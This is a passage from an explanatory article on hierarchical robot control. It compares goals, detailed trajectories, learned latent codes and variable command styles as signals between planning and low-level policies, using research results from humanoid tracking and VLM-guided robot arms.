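in which *x* and *y* give the position of the gripper in the image and the last entry records whether it is open. The system draws this path onto the camera image as a coloured line, with circles where the gripper opens or closes. The low-level policy receives the marked image together with three-dimensional measurements of the scene, and works out the movements. The VLM need run only once or a few times per task.

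The two levels learned from different kinds and amounts of data. Li and colleagues trained the VLM on 770,000 examples of locating things in images, 320,000 simulated paths and about 110,000 paths from existing robot recordings, none of them from the setting where they tested it. They also included 660,000 general questions about images to preserve its broader knowledge. A path records only where the gripper went, so in principle the VLM could also learn from ordinary video without motor commands. The low-level policy needs motor commands, and it learned from just 320 demonstrations by remote control.

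On 74 real tasks with unfamiliar objects, wording and lighting, HAMSTER's success rate was on average 20 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, a flat VLA fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Li and colleagues also trained OpenVLA on the simulated data, but in a smaller test this did not help (it scored 0.54 with the data and 0.58 without). In simulation, giving a low-level policy paths raised its average success from 0.35 to 0.46 across changes in colour, texture, size and camera position. On five of the tasks, a policy with paths and half the demonstrations scored 0.36, twice the score of a policy with all the demonstrations and no paths.

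These results show that the VLM gave the policy useful information. They are weaker evidence that the policy needed a whole path, because the policy without paths received nothing from a VLM. Marking the right object alone might have produced part of the gain.

HAMSTER's instructions are also limited in what they can express, because a line on a flat image conveys neither force nor rotation. The low-level policy still has to determine how hard to grip and how to turn the wrist.

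### Planning and tracking

The classic way to use a detailed instruction is plan-and-track control. A planner computes a reference trajectory, which lists where the robot should be at each step, and the commands that ought to take it there. At every step, the tracker measures the robot's actual position, subtracts it from the planned one, and applies the planned command plus a correction proportional to the error:

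$$u_t = \bar{u}_t + k\,(r_t - x_t)$$

Here *ū* is the planned command, *r* the planned position, *x* the actual position and *k* the gain, which sets the strength of the correction.

A cart on a rail should advance one metre per step. Each command is a distance to move, and the gain is 0.5. During the step that begins at position 1, something pushes the cart back 0.8 metres.

| Step | Planned position | Position with planned commands only | Position with tracking | Tracker's command |
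|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.05 |

Corrections halve the error at every step, and without them the cart stays 0.8 metres behind for the rest of the run. The planned command is just as necessary, because a tracker that only corrected errors could not move without one and would end up two metres behind the plan.

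The plan in this example fixes every position and every command, yet the tracker still had to compute 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1. The planner could have supplied those numbers only by predicting the push. Tracking does not remove every error. A headwind that pushes the cart back 0.2 metres per step would leave it permanently 0.4 metres behind. A higher gain would shrink that gap, but with a gain above 2 each correction would overshoot by more than the original error, and the cart's swings would keep growing.

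A push in the other direction shows the main weakness of tracking. If the cart is 0.8 metres ahead of the plan, the tracker cuts its next command to 0.6 to let the plan catch up. This wastes time if the cart only has to reach the end of the rail, and it violates the minimum intervention principle. Defenders of detailed instructions can reply that the plan should include only the quantities that matter, and designers of humanoid robots have done something close to this.

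### Humanoids that follow a reference motion

In whole-body motion tracking, the signal is a sequence of full-body poses, usually recorded from a person and adapted to the robot's proportions. A low-level policy is trained by reinforcement learning to reproduce them without falling. Three recent systems do this on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motors.

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) rewards the policy for matching the position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate of selected body parts. Each of the four contributes exp(−*ē*/σ²) to the reward, where *ē* is the average squared error and σ sets the tolerance. The training settings were the same for every motion, and the real robot performed 29 demanding clips, including sprints, two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn.

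The reference leaves the robot some freedom. Liao and colleagues found that some drift across the floor was inevitable, so they shift the reference along with the robot, keeping the planned height but using the robot's location and heading. If a shove moves the robot half a metre to the left, it can carry on dancing there, though an optional reward draws it back to the original route. They also keep the joints fairly soft. Each joint behaves like a damped spring with stiffness *k*<sub>p</sub> = *I*ω² and damping *k*<sub>d</sub> = 2*I*ζω, where *I* is the motor's effective inertia at the joint, ω is a natural frequency of 10 Hz and ζ is 2. Stiffer joints would follow the reference more exactly in simulation, but on a real robot they amplify sensor noise and absorb impacts badly.

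*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. A planner running at 10 Hz turns a command such as a walking speed into 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of whole-body motion. A policy running at 50 Hz turns that motion into target angles for the joints, and a simple controller at each joint tracks them. The system therefore plans and tracks at two levels, the whole body and the individual motor. The largest policy has 42 million parameters and learned from 611 hours of recorded motion. In simulation it completed 99.6 per cent of 7,016 clips of kinds absent from its training. A clip counted as a failure if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot strayed more than 25 centimetres from the reference. The real robot completed 123 of 124 motions.

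Luo and colleagues attribute this to the detail of the signal. Every frame contains a target pose to learn from, so the same reward works for dancing, crawling and boxing. They also compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a specialist walking controller, at commanded speeds of up to five metres a second. SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report*, repeated the walking test with the newest of the three systems. Their controller had also learned from a huge collection of motions, but they sent it only a command for the pelvis. It stayed upright in 98.5 per cent of runs, the same share as SONIC. This suggests a different reading of the earlier result, that the detail mattered most during training and that a controller trained on it may not need a full reference for every walk.

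HoloMotion-2 can also follow complete references, and Liu and colleagues compared it with other trackers on two benchmarks. *HumanTracker* (2026) is based on recordings of 24 professional performers. MotionChallenge consists of 129,561 motions from a public collection that was part of HoloMotion-2's training data.

| Measure | HoloMotion-2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| HumanTracker: motions completed (%) | 90.0 | 89.4 |
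| HumanTracker: motions on the ground completed (%) | 28.7 | 19.5 |
| HumanTracker: average joint error (radians) | 0.058 | 0.123 |
| MotionChallenge: motions completed (%) | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| MotionChallenge: position error after removing drift (mm) | 19.7 | 33.5 |
| MotionChallenge: position error including drift (mm) | 104.6 | 111.7 |

HoloMotion-2 follows the reference more closely, but the two complete a similar share of the motions. Both still fail most of the time when the robot has to move on the ground, even though the reference specifies the entire pose.

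Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of requiring an exact route. They trained one version to follow the reference's position in the room and another to follow it relative to the robot's own position, with some noise. The first drifted less but completed slightly fewer motions. Correcting a harmless deviation therefore makes it harder for the robot to balance, as well as taking extra effort.

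These reference motions don't include the pushes that the robot will meet. Luo and colleagues shoved the simulated robot at random during training so the policy would learn to recover. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, report that their trackers kept a real G1 balanced under external disturbances. The cart's tracker did the same job on a smaller scale.

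### Checking a plan before the robot moves

A trajectory specifies how the robot's elbow will move, so a program can calculate whether the elbow will hit the door frame. The instruction "walk to the shelf" doesn't include that information.

Liao and colleagues built such a check into the second half of BeyondMimic. They trained a model to predict a short stretch of future body positions together with the actions that would produce them. While generating a prediction, the system adds a penalty of −ln(*d*) for every body part at every step, where *d* is the clearance from the nearest obstacle in metres. A clearance of half a metre adds 0.7, and one of five centimetres adds 3.0. Very close to an obstacle, a different formula keeps the penalty finite. Before the robot acts on the prediction, the system adjusts it to reduce the total penalty. The robot avoided obstacles this way without retraining,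 although it relied on an external motion-capture system to locate itself and the obstacles.

Such a check applies only to the plan, and the robot will depart from it. The MotionChallenge figures suggest how large a safety margin is needed. HoloMotion-2's body parts were about 2 centimetres from their planned positions relative to one another, but more than 10 centimetres off in the room, because drift accumulates. If a plan cleared the door frame by 5 centimetres, it would pass the check, but the robot might still hit the frame. Allowing the robot to drift helps it keep its balance but makes the check less reliable.

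People can also check instructions if they are in words. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to predict a short phrase, which they call a language motion, before each action. Examples are "move arm forward" and "rotate arm right". A program generated more than 2,500 of these phrases from the robot's recorded movements, so no one had to write labels. A single model with 55 billion parameters predicts the phrase from the image and the task, then predicts the action from the image, the task and the phrase. The phrase leaves the speed and exact direction open. For example, "move arm forward" made the arm tilt towards a napkin dispenser in one task and steer round a cereal dispenser in another.

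On eight difficult kitchen tasks, with ten trials each, RT-H succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for RT-2, a flat model with the same architecture. Both of RT-H's steps use the same network and the same image, so the upper level had no information that the lower level lacked. Belkhale and colleagues attribute the improvement to the phrases, which they say show what different tasks have in common. For example, pouring from a cup and picking up a can require the same motions until the robot has grasped the object.

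A person can also read the phrase on a screen and replace it if it is wrong. Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 corrected attempts for each task and retrained only how the robot chooses phrases, which raised success to 63 per cent. RT-2, given the same number of corrections by remote control, fell to 13 per cent. The phrases also exposed faults. In one task the robot kept getting stuck after grasping a packet, and the display showed that it was still predicting "close gripper".

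RT-H's results also show a drawback of detailed instructions. On held-out recordings from the more varied tasks, the model's mean squared error in predicting actions was 23.6, compared with 27.7 for RT-2. RT-H's error fell to 17.8 when it was given the correct phrases, so choosing the phrase was a major source of error, much as choosing subgoals was for Caselli and colleagues. Belkhale and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which finer phrases give more guidance but are harder to predict.

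### What the planner needs to know about the body

A planner that sends poses needs an accurate model of what the robot's body can do, whereas a planner that sends a destination can largely omit details such as how the knees move. What a body can do also differs between robots, and Gao and colleagues point out that a motion that suits one arm may be out of reach for another. Liao and colleagues describe a "planning-control gap", in which a planner produces motions unlike any that the tracker was trained to follow.

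Designers close this gap by restricting the references. Luo and colleagues began with about 700 hours of human motion and removed activities that the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting. They also smoothed the commands so that the tracker never received an instruction to switch instantly from six metres a second forwards to six backwards. *OmniTrack* (2026) goes further by converting the recordings into motions that obey the robot's physics before training the tracker. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) reports that about 3.5 hours of carefully selected motion were enough to train a general tracker. These methods all require knowledge of the robot's body, but engineers can build in much of that knowledge before the robot runs.

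Detailed instructions still have to be produced, and Liu and colleagues argue that high-level controllers are already overloaded with reasoning about the task and should not also have to generate precise whole-body motion. They sent dense references themselves when the robot had to open a refrigerator and take out a bottle, because contact with objects requires precision, and the robot succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. For boxing, they sent targets for only the pelvis, wrists and ankles. On HumanTracker, using only those five points reduced the share of completed motions slightly, from 90.0 to 88.7 per cent, but more than doubled the average joint error.

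Luo and colleagues tested the burden of giving detailed instructions by connecting a VLA to SONIC. When the VLA had to output explicit whole-body poses, it completed an average of 27 per cent of trials across three tasks and never managed to carry a soda can to a bin and throw it in. Small errors in a long list of numbers caused large tracking failures. When the VLA instead output a code that SONIC had learned during training, the average rose to 68 per cent.

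## The case for letting training decide what the signal says

SONIC learned its code during training instead of using a format for goals or instructions that an engineer had chosen. Supporters of learned codes argue that a designer who prescribes the signal has to guess which details the low-level controller will need, and may include too few or too many. Training can adjust the signal until it suits both levels. Designers also have no agreed biological format to copy, because the neuroscientists Karl Friston and Emanuel Todorov disagree about what the brain's signals to the spinal cord mean.

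Heess and colleagues (2016) developed an early version of this approach in the modulated locomotor controllers that drove the simulated snake. Training with a temporary high-level controller determined what the signal to the low-level controller meant, but the low-level controller learned only the movements that its training task happened to require. Later researchers took a much wider range of movements from recordings of people.

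### Neural probabilistic motor primitives

A motor primitive is a short piece of movement that a controller can reuse and combine with others. In *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control*, Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues (2018) used a simulated humanoid and a public library of motion-capture recordings to build a learned code for thousands of these primitives.

They first cut the recordings into clips of roughly two to six seconds. Just over half showed walking, running, jumping and turning, and most of the rest showed someone standing and moving their hands. They then trained a separate tracking policy for each of the 2,707 clips. Each of these experts could perform only one movement, though it could withstand moderate disturbances.

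The next step was distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of others. In the version that worked best, Merel and colleagues ran each expert 100 times with random noise in its actions. At every step they recorded the action the expert would have taken without the noise, so the data included corrections for slightly wrong positions. In the new network, an encoder received the reference motion up to five steps ahead, along with the previous code, and produced a code *z* of 60 numbers. A decoder received *z* and the body's current state, and produced the action. The decoder had no direct access to the reference motion, so its information about the intended movement had to come through *z*.

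Finally, they kept the decoder as a low-level controller and replaced the encoder with a new high-level policy. They trained this policy with reinforcement learning, and it acted only by choosing *z* at every step.

Merel and colleagues tested what the code left to the decoder by computing the whole sequence of codes for a movement in advance and playing it back. The decoder performed the movement and kept the body stable without any updates to the codes. When they instead played back a fixed sequence of motor commands, even a tiny disturbance almost always made the humanoid fail. The codes therefore described the movement closely but left balance to the decoder.

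New high-level policies could reuse the decoder for other tasks. In one task, the humanoid was rewarded only for reaching a target, which jumped to a new place after each success. The policy learned the necessary sharp turns and changes of speed, and the movements looked fairly human although the reward did not depend on this. Other policies matched a changing target speed, crossed bumpy ground that they could not observe, and used camera images to jump over gaps.

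The system was less reliable at imitating unfamiliar clips, including some of jumping and walking backwards. Merel and colleagues took clips on which it scored less than half as well as an expert and searched directly for better codes, leaving the decoder unchanged. The median score rose from 43 to 78 per cent of the expert's. The decoder could already perform much of what these clips required, but the encoder had produced poor codes. Caselli and colleagues later found the same weakness in a planner that chose subgoals.

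### How a penalty sets the amount of detail

Without some restriction, the encoder could use *z* to copy every detail of the reference motion. Merel and colleagues prevented this with a penalty on information. In general form, training maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{task performance}] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]$$

Here *x* is the information available to the high-level controller, and *q*(*z*|*x*) gives the probability of each code it might send. The prior *p*(*z*) is a reference distribution of codes that does not depend on *x*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution is from the second:

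$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]$$

If the high-level controller draws its codes from the prior whatever the situation, the divergence is zero and the codes give the low-level controller no information about the situation. The divergence grows as the codes depend more closely on the situation. Its average is an upper limit on how much information *z* contains about *x*, and *β* sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

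A one-number code shows how the price works. Suppose *x* is how sharply the robot should turn, and it varies between situations with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The high-level controller sends *z* = *αx* + noise, where the noise has variance 1 − *α*², so *z* has the same overall distribution as the prior. The low-level controller's best estimate of *x* is *αz*, with an average squared error of *D* = 1 − *α*². The average divergence is then ½ ln(1/*D*). If task performance is minus the squared error, training maximizes

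$$J = -D - \frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{1}{D}$$

For any *β* below 2, the best error is *D* = *β*/2. Above that price, sending information is never worthwhile.

| *β* | Average squared error | Information in the code (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 0 |

When *β* is near zero, the code carries every detail that improves performance even slightly, so it approaches a detailed instruction. When *β* is large, the code carries almost nothing, and the low-level controller is partially autonomous, doing whatever is usually best in its current state.

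The penalty also affects which details remain. The designer sets *β*, and training determines which details reduce error enough to keep. Suppose the code could also describe a preferred foot position, and an error there matters a tenth as much as the same error in the turn. At *β* = 0.5, training keeps one bit about the turn and nothing about the foot. The foot position enters the code only when *β* falls below 0.2.

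In the humanoid's case, task performance was the log of the probability that the decoder gave to the expert's action. The prior favoured codes close to the previous one:

$$z_t = 0.95\,z_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

The training penalty is larger when the code changes abruptly from one step to the next. Imitation became worse when Merel and colleagues removed this link between successive codes, and also when they cut the code from 60 numbers to 20.

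Imitation was best with a medium penalty, *β* = 0.1. With *β* = 0.001, high-level policies for new tasks learned more slowly and ended with lower scores than with stronger penalties. Under stronger penalties the humanoid was also less likely to fall at the start of training, when the high-level policy was still sending more or less arbitrary codes. A likely reason is that a strong penalty packs the useful codes closely together, so most codes from an untrained policy produce a sensible movement. A weak penalty allows gaps between the useful codes, where the decoder was not trained.

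These values of *β* cannot be compared with those in the table, because the two examples measure performance in different units. The designer still has to find a good value of *β* by trial. Training will also drop any detail that the performance measure ignores. If training does not penalize spilling the coffee, the code will not include "hold the cup level", even when *β* is very low.

### Expressive skills and transferable skills

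The prior can be a fixed formula, but it can also be a second policy that learns from earlier tasks to predict the next code, without being told the current task. The penalty is then small for habitual choices and large for unusual ones. Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated how much information such a prior should receive.

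They proved two results that pull in opposite directions. If *p* and *q* are the distributions of a network's inputs in the old and new tasks, and **c** is a subset of the inputs **b**, then

$$D_{KL}(p(\mathbf{b})\,\|\,q(\mathbf{b})) \ge D_{KL}(p(\mathbf{c})\,\|\,q(\mathbf{c}))$$

Extra inputs can therefore only increase the difference between the old tasks and the new one, and a prior that depends on many inputs is more likely to meet unfamiliar ones. The second result is that extra inputs let the prior copy the original behaviour more closely. The prior therefore needs enough inputs to learn habits that aren't too general to help, but not so many that the habits are specific to the old tasks.

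Salter and colleagues tested this in simulation. In one set of tasks, the agent first learned from examples of travelling through two corridors in any order, and then had to travel through two or four corridors in a particular order. In the other, it learned from examples of stacking two blocks, always the lighter on the heavier, and then had to stack four. They froze the low-level policy and the prior after the first stage and trained a new high-level policy for each task.

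| What the prior received | Two corridors (maximum 1) | Four corridors (maximum 8) | Four blocks (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned prior | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| Current observation | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| The last step as well | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| The last 10 steps | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| The last 20 steps | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
| The last 20 steps, with a learned filter | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |

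The scores are averages over seven random seeds. When the prior received the last 20 steps instead of one, it copied the block-stacking behaviour more accurately but was much less useful on the new task. The best version received all 20 steps through a filter, and a penalty during training encouraged the filter to attend to few of them. It ended up relying mainly on recent actions.

The agent in the first row had the same reusable low-level skills as the others, but without a learned prior it never stacked a block. It tried skills in an incoherent order and often switched between blocks before it had placed one. A good code is of limited use if the high-level controller has no guidance about which codes to try.

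This is indirect evidence about the signal. Salter and colleagues varied the information that the upper level's habits were based on, but the low-level policy received the current observation and a code in every version. They did not vary *β* to make the code more or less detailed. Their experiment does show that learning what information to keep worked better than any of the fixed choices they tried, which is the general claim supporters of learned codes make.

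### Codes in current robots

*From LLMs to Actions* (Shentu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to robots with a VLM at the upper level. Its system, Latent Codes as Bridges, joined a VLM called LLaVA to a low-level policy that could already follow short written commands. The researchers added one new symbol to the VLM's vocabulary. When a person asks for an action, the VLM answers in words and includes this symbol. The VLM's internal vector at that symbol becomes the code, which the low-level policy receives in place of a written command.

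Shentu and colleagues first trained the VLM while keeping the low-level policy fixed, so the codes would match what the policy could already use. The training objective rewarded correct actions and correct text. They found they also needed a third term, which kept each code close to a standard numerical representation of the written subtask. Training therefore did not determine the codes' meaning freely, because this term tied them to language.

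On Language Table, a simulated benchmark in which a robot pushes coloured blocks, the system averaged 80 per cent success across the five original tasks, compared with 77 per cent for the low-level policy alone, though it did slightly worse on one of them. In longer sorting tasks, the VLM updated its code only once every 40 steps, with no loss of performance. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm carries out chains of five instructions, the system was tested in an unfamiliar setting with reworded instructions. It completed the first instruction in 73.6 per cent of trials and all five in 9.9 per cent, compared with 65.2 and 6.1 per cent for the low-level policy alone, given the same instructions as text.

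The CALVIN comparison changes two things at once, because adding the code also added a VLM that could interpret the reworded instructions. A set of puzzles, such as pushing the block nearest a corner to another block of the same colour, tested the code more fairly. Shentu and colleagues trained one copy of LLaVA to write the exact command the policy needed, and it did about as well as a system that received the correct command. The learned code matched or exceeded that result. Accurate written commands were therefore nearly sufficient for these tasks, and the code had a modest advantage.

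Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, uses a learned code on real machines. Figure's *Helix* describes the first version, from 2025, which controlled the upper body. A VLM produced a code 7 to 9 times a second, and a faster policy used it to choose movements 200 times a second, or about 22 to 29 times per code. Figure trained the two together, so the VLM learned what to put in the code as the policy learned to use it.

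Helix 02 extended this to the whole body in 2026. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* explains that the VLM still sends codes to a 200 Hz policy. That policy now sends target positions for every joint to a third network, which tracks them at 1,000 Hz and maintains balance. The third network has 10 million parameters and learned in simulation from more than 1,000 hours of human motion. Helix 02 therefore uses a learned code at the top of the hierarchy and detailed instructions below it. The code does not have to describe footsteps or how to coordinate the arms and legs.

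In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions over four minutes. It closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. However, The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure published no error rate and did not say how many attempts the video took.

Success rates are available for the latest version, Helix 2.5, which Figure announced in September 2026. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, reproduces them. The robot tidied toys, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where Figure had collected no training data. It completed the whole task in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, ranging from 40 per cent for toys to 67 per cent for beds. The same architecture without pretraining on recordings of human activity succeeded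 35 times. Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 also needed half as much task-specific data as a comparable Helix 02 behaviour.

Figure kept the architecture the same in both conditions, so these impressive results measure the value of pretraining. It is also unclear how much of the earlier division between levels remains. PyTorchKR notes that Helix 02 started from a pretrained VLM, whereas Helix 2.5 started from random weights.

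NVIDIA's GR00T models have a similar layout. *System Implementation*, a Carnegie Mellon University student project page, describes version N1.5. A slow upper network takes in images and text and outputs a vector. A second network, a diffusion transformer, starts from random numbers and uses the vector to refine them in stages into joint movements. The students recorded more than 150 remote-controlled demonstrations for one task. They also used a separate whole-body controller to handle the weight of the containers the robot carried.

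Neither Helix nor GR00T includes a test where only the signal changed. SONIC comes closest, since the same low-level controller performed much better with learned codes than with explicit poses, but that comparison did not include sentences.

### Reading and correcting a code

The most common objection to learned codes is that people cannot read them. A person could read RT-H's phrases and replace them, but could not interpret a list of 60 numbers, let alone type a better one while the robot was moving.

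Merel and colleagues nevertheless call their module interpretable. When they reduced the codes to three dimensions and plotted them, they could compare the codes for a failed jump with those for a better one. In some cases they could also join the codes for two movements end to end and obtain a smooth transition. This helps a researcher who has time to analyse the system, but not a person who has to step in during a task.

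Latent Codes as Bridges offers a different reply, because the VLM can produce both a sentence and a code. Asked to move the block nearest the bottom right corner to one of a similar colour, it might write that it will move the blue cube to the blue moon-shaped block. The sentence comes before the code, so it can influence the code, and a person could in principle correct the sentence first. But the low-level policy receives only the code, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. Shentu and colleagues report no test of how editing the sentence changes behaviour.

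Language has limits as a signal. Shentu and colleagues give the example of a robot dancing to a song, which would be very hard to direct with step-by-step sentences. A code can distinguish between two turns of the wrist that have no separate names. Their experiments do not test this advantage, because every task came with a written description. The motion-capture work provides stronger evidence, since its code covered thousands of movements without any labels.

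### Training both levels to share a code

A second objection is that a code works only between controllers that have learned it. Shi and colleagues could replace the upper level of Hi Robot with GPT-4o or a person because the low-level controller accepted English. A new upper level would first need training to use a learned code. If engineers retrain the lower level, the old codes may produce different movements. Gao and colleagues note that slow planning and fast correction can coexist only if their outputs remain consistent. With a learned code, that consistency depends entirely on training.

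Earlier experiments also show that training does not always find a good signal. FeUdal Networks did markedly worse when Vezhnevets and colleagues trained both levels as a single network, and HIRO failed completely with a learned goal space. In those systems, the levels had to learn a signal while learning to act. Merel and colleagues avoided this problem by using competent experts to set the code before any high-level policy used it. Shentu and colleagues began with a low-level policy that already worked.

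Supporters reply that joint training is partly an advantage. If the low-level policy handles some commands badly, the upper level can learn codes that work better, which it cannot do if it calls on a fixed set of skills. Shentu and colleagues add that training a VLM through its written commands can damage its ability to plan and reason, while using a separate symbol for actions leaves its representations of ordinary words intact. In their tests, a copy of LLaVA trained to write exact commands lost its ability to converse, but the version that used a code kept it.

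Sharing a code also requires less training if the low-level controller stays fixed. Merel and colleagues trained one decoder and reused it for several tasks, so only the high-level policies needed further training. Their encoder could also translate a short reference motion into codes, which lets people and planners command the decoder without learning the code. The failures on unfamiliar clips show that this translation can be poor even when the decoder can produce the movement.

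## The case for varying the level of detail

Passing goals, passing details and learning a code all fix the format of the signal before the robot starts work, so the high-level controller has to use the same format for every task and at every moment. The fourth position is that no single format suits every situation, so the high-level controller should choose the level of detail as it goes. The robot carrying coffee needs only a destination while the corridor is empty, but it may need a path through a cluttered doorway, and it has to keep the cup at a precise angle throughout.

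Varying the level of detail also gives the robot another way to recover from failure. If the low-level controller does not recognize the object named in the goal, repeating the goal will probably fail again, but a different kind of instruction might work.

All this depends on how steerable the low-level controller is. A VLM may identify exactly where to grasp an object, but this is useless if the VLA below it cannot follow a command that specifies the location.

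### One robot arm, six kinds of command

Chen and colleagues tested this position most directly with Steerable Policies, VLAs that control a small robot arm. They argue that recordings of robots contain far more than their labels describe. A recording labelled "wipe the table with the towel on the left" also shows what a towel looks like, how to grasp one and how to move left. More varied labels would let a high-level controller use each of these abilities separately.

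They therefore trained the VLA on six styles of command:

| Style | Example | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" | the final outcome |
| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" | the next step |
| Atomic motion | "move left" | a direction or gripper action, without naming an object |
| Gripper trace | "move from [x₁, y₁] to [x₂, y₂]" | positions in the image that the gripper should pass through |
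| Point | "grasp the object at [x, y]" | a relevant place in the image |
| Combination | "move left from [x, y] to the carrot" | a mixture of the above |

All six are text, so a VLM can write any of them.

The recordings came from Bridge, a public dataset with about 38,000 task labels. Software did nearly all the relabelling. A program described the arm's movements in short phrases, vision models identified the objects and followed them through each video, and a small detector, trained on 100 images that people had marked by hand, located the gripper. Google's Gemini 2.0 then divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and restated each one in the different styles. This produced nearly two million commands, about ten for each subtask.

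Chen and colleagues trained the VLA by ordinary behavioural cloning, except that they paired each frame with a command drawn at random from those that fitted it. The same movement towards a carrot might appear once with "put the carrot in the pot" and another time with "move right and down". They did not have to record any new demonstrations.

### A person as the high-level controller

A hierarchy can fail because the VLA cannot follow good commands or because the high-level controller does not choose them. To test the VLA separately, Chen and colleagues had a person choose the commands. The operator watched the arm, typed a new command when necessary, and clicked on the camera image to fill in any coordinates. When free to use any style of command, the operator succeeded in nearly 100 per cent of trials. The tasks included objects that were not in the training data and targets in unusually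 high places.

The operator had to wait at least two seconds between commands, so the VLA had to act on its own in between, as it would under a slow VLM. Without the wait, the operator could have switched between "move left" and "move down" many times a second, in effect driving the arm by remote control, and the result would have shown little about the VLA.

The researchers then restricted the operator to one style at a time. Every style did better than task labels alone, but none did best on every kind of task. Coordinates (points and traces, tested together) worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the VLA could grasp an object at a given place without recognizing its name. Atomic motions worked best for tasks involving left and right, and were the best single style overall. Task and subtask commands were not the best for any group of tasks, but they were reliable for familiar steps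 such as reaching for a known object.

A command as vague as "move left", renewed at most every two seconds, did so well because the VLA had learned habits from its training recordings, in which an arm that moves left is usually on its way to do something. With an empty gripper, it usually moved left and down towards an object that it could pick up. If it was already holding something, it might move left and up towards a container. These habits can also cause mistakes. If a carrot and a cube are both on the right, "move right" might send the arm to either.

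An atomic motion command such as "move left" specifies a direction but leaves the VLA to determine the height, the path and usually the object. In some respects it specifies less than "reach for the carrot" does, so the success of atomic motions is not evidence for micromanagement.

### A VLM in the operator's place

Chen and colleagues built two high-level controllers to replace the person. For the first, they trained a VLM with seven billion parameters to write a short explanation of what the robot should do next, followed by a command. It issued a new command every five steps. This system succeeded in 84.6 per cent of trials, compared with 50.5 per cent for a flat VLA trained on the same demonstrations and 77.5 per cent for a flat VLA that wrote out its reasoning before acting. Without the explanations, the hierarchy's success rate fell to 66.7 per cent.

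The benefit was greatest on unfamiliar tasks. Success rose from 8.3 per cent with the flat VLA to 83.3 per cent when the target was high up, but fell from 87.5 to 75.0 per cent when the task was to move a green or pink spoon. This VLM was trained on commands picked at random from those that suited each scene, not on which style works best, so its results show the value of having many styles available but not of choosing well between them.

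The second controller was Gemini 3.0, used without further training. Its prompt described the strengths and weaknesses of each style and included the earlier images and commands from the current attempt. At each turn, Gemini described the scene, drafted a command at each level of detail, and picked one for the VLA to follow for 20 steps. The researchers excluded gripper traces because Gemini was bad at writing them, so it could not use one of the most detailed styles.

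They compared this system with one in which the same VLM could issue only subtasks. They scored each system by the average share of steps it completed in a set of longer tasks, such as sorting food and stuffed toys into different pots.

| System | Average progress (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Flat VLA | 48 | 5.1 |
| VLM limited to subtasks | 64 | 5.5 |
| VLM with a choice of styles, no written reasoning | 78 | 4.0 |
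| VLM with a choice of styles and written reasoning | 84 | 3.7 |

The 20-point gain over subtasks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point gap between the last two systems could be. The gain varied widely between tasks. Progress on putting a screw on a plate rose from 30 to 80 per cent, but progress on stacking pots on a towel rose only from 60 to 65.

No VLM was limited to atomic motions, the best single style in the operator's tests, so some of the 20 points may come from access to a better style rather than from changing style during the task. Another difference between the published prompts might also matter. The full version let the VLM send the arm back to its starting position when it was stuck, but the subtask version did not mention this option.

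### Changing style after a failure

The logs that Chen and colleagues published show how changing the style of command can help. In one task, the robot had to put "the banana on the right" on a plate. The VLM first gave the banana's position in the image, but the arm went for the wrong banana. At the next turn, the VLM wrote that the position command had failed and switched to a motion command, "move right and down to the banana on the right". The direction could guide the VLA away from the wrong banana even if it had trouble telling the two apart.

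In another log, the VLM switched the other way, from verbal commands to a point, after "lift the mushroom up" and "move down and close gripper onto the mushroom" had both failed to lift the mushroom. After a failure, a different kind of information may therefore help, rather than just more of it.

A VLM limited to subtasks had no such alternative. In one attempt at the screw task, it issued the command "grasp the screw" four times, and the arm picked up a piece of corn twice and a mushroom twice. Each time, the VLM identified the mistake and had the arm release the object, but then it could only repeat the command that had failed.

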